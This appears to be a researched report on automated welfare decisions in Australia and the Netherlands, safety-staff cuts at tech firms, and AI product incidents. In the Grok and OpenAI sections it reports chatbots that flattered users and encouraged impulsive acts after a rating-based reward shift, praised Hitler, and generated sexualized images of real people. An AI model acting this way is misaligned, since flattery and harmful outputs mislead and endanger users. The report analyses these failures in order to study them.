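The courts could have stopped this practice but upheld it for years. The head of the Data Protection Authority called the highest administrative court's rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness" (Dutch News, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021). The court changed its position in October 2019.

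### What Australia promised and delivered

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Accepting the recommendations does not legally oblige the government to carry them out, and progress has been uneven.

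- Cancelled debts (completed): the government decided in 2020 to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). It also refunded what people had paid.
- Legal review (completed): a new Administrative Review Tribunal, established by law, opened in October 2024 to hear appeals against government decisions.
- Other recommendations (partly completed): Dreyfus, Gallagher and Shorten, in *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*, reported as ministers in late 2024 that the government had fully implemented 28. DSS's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* counts 25 of the 26 that applied to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Its data-matching rules were only partly finished.
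- Compensation (under way): the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* expects fixed payments by March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.
- Disclosure (due on December 10, 2026): organizations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies if computer programs make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A human check does not exempt them, as Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, explains.
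- A law on automated decisions (promised): the government accepted this recommendation in 2023. In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

Australia still lacks a law on automated decision-making, the reform most directly aimed at preventing another Robodebt. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own version in September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, the bill would require risk assessments and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments. Parliament has not voted on it.

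People often struggle to find out whether a computer helped decide their case. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), a law article that tests the reforms against a hypothetical flawed system, begins with this problem. Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies legally authorized to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, according to iTnews, and none published a policy on how they used the technology.

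### What the Netherlands promised and delivered

| Reform | Legal status | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate recovery of benefits | Court rulings in 2019, followed by a hardship law in 2020 | In force |
| Compensation | Parents recognized as victims have a legal right to at least €30,000 | Under way; more than 40,000 parents recognized by 2025 |
| Algorithm register, a public website describing government algorithms | Launched in December 2022 on a voluntary basis | Running |
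| Algorithm supervisor | A unit of the Data Protection Authority since January 2023, which coordinates the work of regulators | Running |
| Payment of childcare subsidies directly to providers | Needs new legislation | Planned for 2025, later postponed to 2029 |

The Dutch government changed fairly early the rule that multiplied the effect of each error, but it has not yet replaced the childcare benefit. Paying childcare providers directly would be close to elimination in the hierarchy of controls, because parents would no longer receive large sums that the tax office could later reclaim.

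The register and the supervisor are weaker measures because they make algorithms easier to scrutinize, but somebody still has to find a fault and act on it. In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination went further and urged the government, in non-binding advice, to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

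### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 the education agency DUO used a risk profile to decide which recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. The profile rated students as higher risk if they were younger, attended vocational education, or lived close to their parents. Inspectors then visited some of them at home.

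The profile did not use nationality, but its criteria worked as proxies for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the childcare scandal, defines a proxy as a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with another, as postal code may with ethnicity. In 2023 journalists found that nearly all the students who had challenged DUO's accusations in court had a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile, and an outside investigation confirmed indirect discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 current and former students.

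In both Dutch cases, a risk profile led investigators disproportionately to people with a migration background, who then had to disprove an accusation. The cases also show that deleting nationality from a model may not be enough, since other features can have much the same effect.

The student-grant checks are only a partial test of the reforms because they began long before the childcare scandal became public. But DUO continued them for more than two years after the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government either did not look for the same fault in its other benefit systems or did not find it. A safety management system should prompt this kind of search, such as the airline's check of its other sensors. The algorithm register and supervisor had existed for only about six months when journalists exposed the checks, which is too short to judge either.

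### Australia's automated welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes job seekers who fail to complete compulsory tasks, such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of people who repeatedly failed to complete these tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, they could decide not to penalize someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

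Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a person's payment automatically when an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled in this way before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. After the pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related rule.

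The Ombudsman traced the error to a misunderstanding between the department's policy staff and its lawyers. The policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Quality checks missed the error, and after the department discovered it, there was a significant delay before the pause.

Like Robodebt, the system applied a rule that the law did not support, and the people who lost money were poor. The failure counts as a recurrence if the mechanism is defined as software making benefit decisions without legal authority, but not if it is defined as income averaging, which has no known repeat. The error began before the Royal Commission reported, so the Commission's recommendations could not have prevented it, but it continued for a year after the report.

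There are also signs of improvement. The later error affected far fewer people, and the department reported it to the Ombudsman itself, although several months after the pause. During Robodebt, by contrast, a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to an anti-corruption finding described in Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

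The 2022 law also required the department, DEWR, to set rules protecting people who use digital employment services. DEWR had a draft but postponed it after the Royal Commission so that the rules would match the promised national framework for automated decisions, which still does not exist. In autumn 2026, DEWR was considering public comments on a new draft.

DEWR nevertheless resumed two of the paused penalties on October 26, 2026, including cancellation for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Its head, Duggan, had said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that this would happen only if the software passed testing and staff had better guidance. The cancellations at the center of the Ombudsman's report remain paused until early 2027, while the department builds human decisions into the process.

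Welfare groups opposed the restart of Centrelink payment cancellations because of unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under the same rules in a single year before the pause. That scale supports the groups' caution, since even a 1% error rate would wrongly cancel more than 800 payments a year.

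A newer system has drawn similar complaints. In November 2025 Australia began requiring an automated tool to decide how much support older people receive. Human assessors collect the information but cannot override the result, and by July 2026 people had requested 834 internal reviews, iTnews reports. The Ombudsman is investigating. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house has not.

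### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model from the start. Its Smart Check system scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a real problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes results that the city calculated itself, because privacy law prevented it from sharing its records.

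None of the model's 15 features directly referred to gender or ethnicity, but the first version was still biased. The table shows its results scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group.

| First version | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
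| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

Which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. Flags on Dutch citizens were more often wrong, but non-Dutch citizens who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between them.

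The city then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion. When the city tested the new version on earlier applications, the gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared.

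Improving the model on one measure of fairness did not make it fair on every measure. Suppose reweighting had cut the number of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 177 to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. In the city's data, only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 for Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for their Dutch counterparts. Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

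From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the new version on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-Dutch citizens, the opposite of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city shelved the system because it was neither fairer nor more efficient.

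The model flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number. The reversed bias is harder to explain and may have been due to chance, since the pilot lasted three months.

Smart Check's model fix passed a test on old data but failed in use. The limited pilot, an organizational measure, revealed the failure before Amsterdam could adopt the system permanently. But dropping Smart Check did not make the process fair, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had also wrongly investigated women more often than men.

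### Procurement rules

When a government buys a system, it can set conditions before anyone uses it. Three kinds of contract term are particularly useful:

- Testing: the buyer accepts and pays for the system only after it passes tests on the buyer's own data, with separate results for each group.
- Audit rights: the supplier has to give the buyer and independent auditors access to the documentation, data and logs they need to check the system.
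- Exit clauses: the buyer can end the contract if the system fails, and take its data to another supplier.

The consultancy Accenture built a welfare fraud model for Rotterdam that discriminated by ethnicity, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have identified the bias before they introduced the model, by examining the categories it used.

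A buyer should hold back part of the payment until after a live pilot, because a system that passes a fairness comparison on old applications can still fail in use. Suppose a contract had required that no group be wrongly flagged more than 1.1 times as often as another. Smart Check's first version would have failed because it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 1.3 times as often as Dutch citizens. The reweighted version would have passed the nationality comparison on old applications, then failed in the live pilot, where it wrongly flagged women 1.22 times as often as men.

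In 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set of template contract clauses for AI, covering documentation, human oversight and audits. The clauses are voluntary, but the EU AI Act separately imposes duties on some public bodies that use AI. In the US, the White House told federal agencies in April 2025 to write contracts that let them monitor an AI system's performance and switch suppliers more easily.

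Procurement rules do not cover systems that governments build for themselves, as Amsterdam did, unless officials apply the same tests to their own work. Testing software against its specification would also not have stopped Robodebt, because the specification was unlawful. To prevent such a failure, the buyer's lawyers would have to confirm the legal basis of each rule before programmers code it, and again whenever the law changes.

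A signed contract shows only that a buyer has adopted these terms. Evidence that the terms work would include how often buyers rejected or changed a system because of a test or audit, and whether fewer people then faced wrongful investigations. Comparing Rotterdam and Amsterdam suggests that testing may help, since Amsterdam tested for bias and stopped after a short pilot. But the cities used different models, so the comparison cannot show how much a contract clause would achieve.

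## Safety staffing, release procedures and guardrails in consumer AI products

Consumers who use a chatbot have to accept the company's terms. They can't demand tests or audit rights, as a city buying a fraud-detection model can, so they depend heavily on the company's own safety staff. Several large technology companies have cut their safety staff since 2022.

### From a complaint to a changed product

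Trust-and-safety teams deal with harmful content and behavior on a service. Responsible-AI teams look for problems in AI systems, usually before release. Suppose a woman reports that someone has used a chatbot to undress her in a photo:

1. A moderator reads the report, removes the image and decides whether to suspend the user who requested it.
2. An analyst searches for similar reports and finds 400 from the same week.
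3. Policy staff decide what the chatbot should refuse, such as any edit that removes a real person's clothes.
4. Engineers retrain the model or add a filter, and turn the complaint into a test for future versions.
5. A manager decides whether to release the change, and whether to switch the feature off until it is ready.

Cutting moderators can slow the first step, reviewing reports, within days. Suppose a team can review 3,100 reports a day and receives 3,000. A 10% cut reduces its capacity to 2,790, so the backlog grows by 210 reports a day and reaches 6,300 after 30 days. Cutting analysts or engineers takes longer to have a visible effect, because moderators keep removing images even though nobody stops the chatbot from making more. Losing a responsible-AI team may not matter until the next product launch.

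### The cuts at Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used a legal notice to obtain staffing figures from the company and published the worldwide numbers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff | Day before the purchase | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
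| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter's median time to respond to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay mattered more for direct messages because Twitter had no automated tools to detect hate in them and relied on users' reports.

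One would expect slower responses after such cuts, but the workload also grew. eSafety's published totals imply that reports of hateful conduct in Australia rose from about 3,100 to 3,800 a day. Reviewers upheld a similar share of these reports before the purchase (0.86%) and afterward (0.75%).

Twitter also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct, and gave them no extra scrutiny. In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called it "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it combined deep safety cuts with thousands of reinstatements. Her prediction is reasonable, but it is about the combined effect of the two changes.

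### Hateful posts before and after the purchase

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that among users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022, the use of hate speech quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. It then fell, but often stayed above the previous month's highest levels.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English-language posts that contained slurs and used software to remove those unlikely to be hateful. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was 50% higher after Musk bought the platform, while posts in general increased by only 8%, so the hateful share of all posts rose by about 39%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%.

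Hickey and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular decision at X, for several reasons:

- Timing: the increase began just before the purchase, so the staff cuts could not have started it. Some users may have expected looser moderation.
- Policy: X reinstated banned accounts and, in April 2023, deleted protections for transgender people from its rules. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, far more than those with racist or homophobic slurs.
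- Events: the US held midterm elections in November 2022, and a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman set off a surge of abuse the following April. Without the worst week, the overall increase is 44%.
- Users: some people left for other platforms, which changed the mix of those who remained.
- Data: X cut off the researchers' access, and their sample shrank from 25 minutes of posts a day to five.

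The cuts may still have made the increase larger or longer. More recent evidence from the UK suggests that faster review does not ensure effective removal. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within set times (Ofcom, 2026). X met the targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

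### Cuts at Microsoft, Meta and Twitch

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Amazon's streaming service Twitch cut its responsible-AI team at about the same time. Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI work.

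When a company cuts staff in stages, it can be unclear whether an incident came before or after the cut. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, four months after the team had shrunk to seven people and a month before the layoffs. When a company moves specialists into product teams, as Meta did, they may continue the same work or lose the independence to object. None of these companies appears to have published AI incident rates from before and after its cuts.

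Meta measures harmful content on Facebook as a share of content views. In early 2025 it relaxed its rules and reduced automated enforcement. For the first quarter, it reported that bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, while mistaken enforcement in the US fell by about half. The rise followed a policy change, but if a company had also cut staff that quarter, it could easily have mistakenly blamed the staff cuts.

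### Grok's repeated incidents

Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers users' posts on X. Grok was involved in four major incidents between February 2025 and January 2026.

| Incident | Company's explanation | Change to the product | Change in procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignored sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation | One employee changed the system prompt | xAI restored the prompt | None known |
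| May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt | xAI restored the prompt | xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor answers around the clock |
| July 2025: Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic claims | An update brought back old instructions | xAI paused replies, removed the old code and reworked the system | xAI published the new prompt |
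| December 2025 and January 2026: Grok made sexualized images of real people | Musk said that "adversarial hacking" could produce unexpected results | X and xAI restricted image generation and editing | xAI recruited safety staff |

The May incident repeated the February one, since both times someone changed Grok's prompt without effective review. xAI blamed the February change on a recent hire (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). By May the company had a review process, but whoever edited the prompt bypassed it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reports that xAI then promised stricter procedures.

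Less than eight weeks later, Grok failed again. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The instruction was in the published prompt, so outsiders could read it but not block it. Grok repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to a letter from US lawmakers, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours. A monitoring team with the power to pause Grok should have stopped it much sooner. Either the promised team was not yet working, it missed the posts, or it lacked that power.

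xAI and Musk also gave three different explanations, each of which calls for a different remedy. xAI blamed old code, which engineers can delete. Musk first said that Grok was too willing to follow users' instructions, which suggests a need for better resistance to manipulation. He later blamed the underlying model and said that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, Maginative reports. If he was right, only retraining would help, since a prompt is a weak control.

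### Sexualized images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photo of a real person. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

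Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Understaffing was only part of the problem. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce such images, and had struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. xAI had also loosened its rules on sexual material as it tried to attract users. X's main filter for child abuse images compared uploads with a database of known ones, so it could not recognize newly generated images.

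EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Extra staff might not have helped much with a hazard that X did not count as its own.

xAI did not comment for days. News reports quoted an apology from Grok, but the chatbot had generated it at a user's request, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out, so it was not evidence that anyone was reviewing the failure. In January 2026 X limited image generation to paying users and geoblocked some functions where the content was illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. X also said it had stopped the Grok account from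 editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", Storey reports.

These guardrails were incomplete. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. In June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on xAI's platform, though some may have predated the restrictions (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualized images when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International. In July, a British member of parliament asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

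The restrictions may still have prevented many images, because they closed the easiest route for people with free accounts. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the 11-day estimate with the same method, which nobody appears to have done. Regulators have not answered the question either. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in October 2026, and Ofcom had concluded that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

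### OpenAI's sycophancy failure

OpenAI had far more safety staff and a more elaborate release process, but also shipped a harmful update. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

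OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a provisional account of what caused the sycophancy. During training, software scores the model's answers on several measures, and the model learns to give answers that score higher. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main score's influence on training.

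As a simplified example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main measure has a weight of 80%, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two measures have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

The update passed through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of ability and behavior generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
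- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A trial with a small number of users went well because they liked the new version.
- Expert testers talked to the model before launch, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' doubts. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer a flattering model in a trial, so the user trial was not an independent check. Detroit police made a similar mistake when they treated a lineup as independent confirmation of a face recognition match.

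OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The company then changed its release rules so that behavioral problems can block a launch even when the user trial looks good. The release process now includes tests for sycophancy, and some updates go first to volunteers.

The later record is mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in a test designed to provoke them. This is evidence of better behavior, but the test was OpenAI's own. Many users missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions. At least one of the deaths came after OpenAI rolled GPT-4o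 back to an earlier version, so the rollback may not have removed the danger. No court had ruled on the claims when the families filed them.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of them. The company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. It also announced model changes for minors, messages directing users to a suicide helpline, and a reminder after an hour of use. After two more families sued in December, it introduced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

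In September 2025, two advocacy groups published a test in which adults spent 50 hours using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers were looking for harmful interactions and had no count from before the changes, so the error rate may have fallen, but it was clearly not low.

Character.AI then went further and, by November 25, 2025, had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This comes close to eliminating the hazard, but it depends on identifying teenagers correctly, and some may have moved to other chatbots. Apparently no one has published a comparison of how many teenagers were harmed before and after the ban.

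### Staff numbers and the authority to act

A company catches a harmful product change when safety staff notice it and managers act on their warning. Safety staff are therefore most useful at companies whose managers usually act on warnings. Suppose staff notice 80% of harmful changes and managers act on 25% of the warnings. The company catches 20% of harmful changes, and a staffing cut that halves the share staff notice lowers this to 10%. If managers act on 90% of warnings, the same cut lowers the catch rate from 72% to 36%.

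At both X and OpenAI, employees noticed signs of trouble and managers released the product anyway. Giving existing staff the power to delay a launch would probably have achieved more than hiring more people. OpenAI's new rules go some way toward giving staff that power, and a good test of the rules would be a case where expert testers stopped a launch even though users liked the model. xAI's hiring will have little effect if managers keep ignoring warnings.

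Twitter is the only case here with figures for both staff cuts and later outcomes. Responses became slower after the cuts, and hateful posts became more common over roughly the same period. The cuts plausibly contributed to both, but these data are not enough to separate their effect from that of the new owner's policies. The evidence for AI products is weaker still, because no study appears to have compared incident rates at different staffing levels.

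A company could randomly assign half of its minor product updates to an extra review by safety staff who can block them, then compare harmful outputs per million conversations after releases with and without that review. It could also add content moderators in different regions at different times and record how quickly they remove harmful content and how many people see it before they remove it.

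## Better models and reduced human vigilance

Extra safety reviewers help only if they keep looking for errors, and they may look less carefully once a better model makes fewer. Two processes can cause this.

Risk compensation occurs when people take less care because they believe a system has become safer. For example, a lawyer who hears that a new chatbot rarely invents court cases may decide to check only half of its citations. Automation complacency occurs when people pay less attention to an automated system because it usually works. A complacent lawyer still opens every citation but no longer reads closely enough to notice that one is wrong.

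Risk compensation is a decision, sometimes a sensible one, so accurate information about error rates or a penalty for mistakes may change it. Complacency is a lapse that people may not notice in themselves, so an organization probably has to redesign the task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that a related term, automation bias, covers both following a system's wrong advice and missing problems it did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip checks when they had many other things to think about.

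### Evidence from car safety

Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) examined US rules from the 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features. He concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In his account, safer cars protected their occupants, but drivers took more risks and killed more people outside the car.

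Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. An exception is *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, which estimates that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, though racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to turn extra safety into speed.

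When models improve, people who review AI output may become less careful to a greater degree than ordinary drivers do when cars become safer. Carelessness saves reviewers time and usually harms someone else, whereas drivers risk being hurt themselves.

### The break-even catch rate

Harms per use equal the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches. This equation shows how far vigilance can fall before it cancels out the benefit of a better model.

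| | Error rate | Catch rate | Harms per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| New model, same vigilance | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| New model, break-even | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| New model, low vigilance | 2% | 40% | 12 |

The general formula is:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (old error rate / new error rate) × (1 − old catch rate)

Here it gives 1 − 5 × 0.1, or 50%. If staff had caught only 60% of the old model's errors, the result would be negative, so the new model would reduce harm even if nobody checked it. Reduced vigilance is therefore most dangerous where staff used to catch nearly every error.

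It can be rational for reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of later work. The best strategy leaves an error in 0.85% of drafts, whether the model errs in 10% of them or 2%. With the better model, checking time falls from about 12 minutes per draft to four, and the catch rate falls from 92% to 58%. The reviewer saves time, but fewer errors remain after review only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. A reviewer who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is can let through up to ten times as many errors as one who judges it correctly.

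Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may respond differently.

### Experiments with human reviewers

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview, and Dell'Acqua knew the answer from the applicants' test scores. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The table shows his estimates for the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period, and excludes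 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters clearly put in less time with the better AI. The evidence that they made worse decisions is weak, because the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52) and the gap in the confidence score was borderline (p = 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's figures show them doing slightly better.

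People also respond to errors they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed in one, three or five of ten attempts to draw a diagram. Participants could then pay to use the tool for a chance to win 50 cents. They offered 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept the same success rates, each use would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so participants lowered their offers by less than the odds justified.

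Prolonged use of AI may also weaken people's skills. Four Polish centers began using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied colonoscopies doctors there performed without AI, before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. The study suggests that doctors may be a weaker backup when the AI is unavailable or wrong, though other changes over those months could have contributed to the fall. It does not show that colonoscopy with AI got worse.

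Most experiments with language models measure how many errors people miss, not whether they miss more as the models improve. According to epocrates, in a 2025 study of doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients, 75% considered the drafts safe, but the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty ones without edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

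Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to a newsletter by Patel, doctors whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice.

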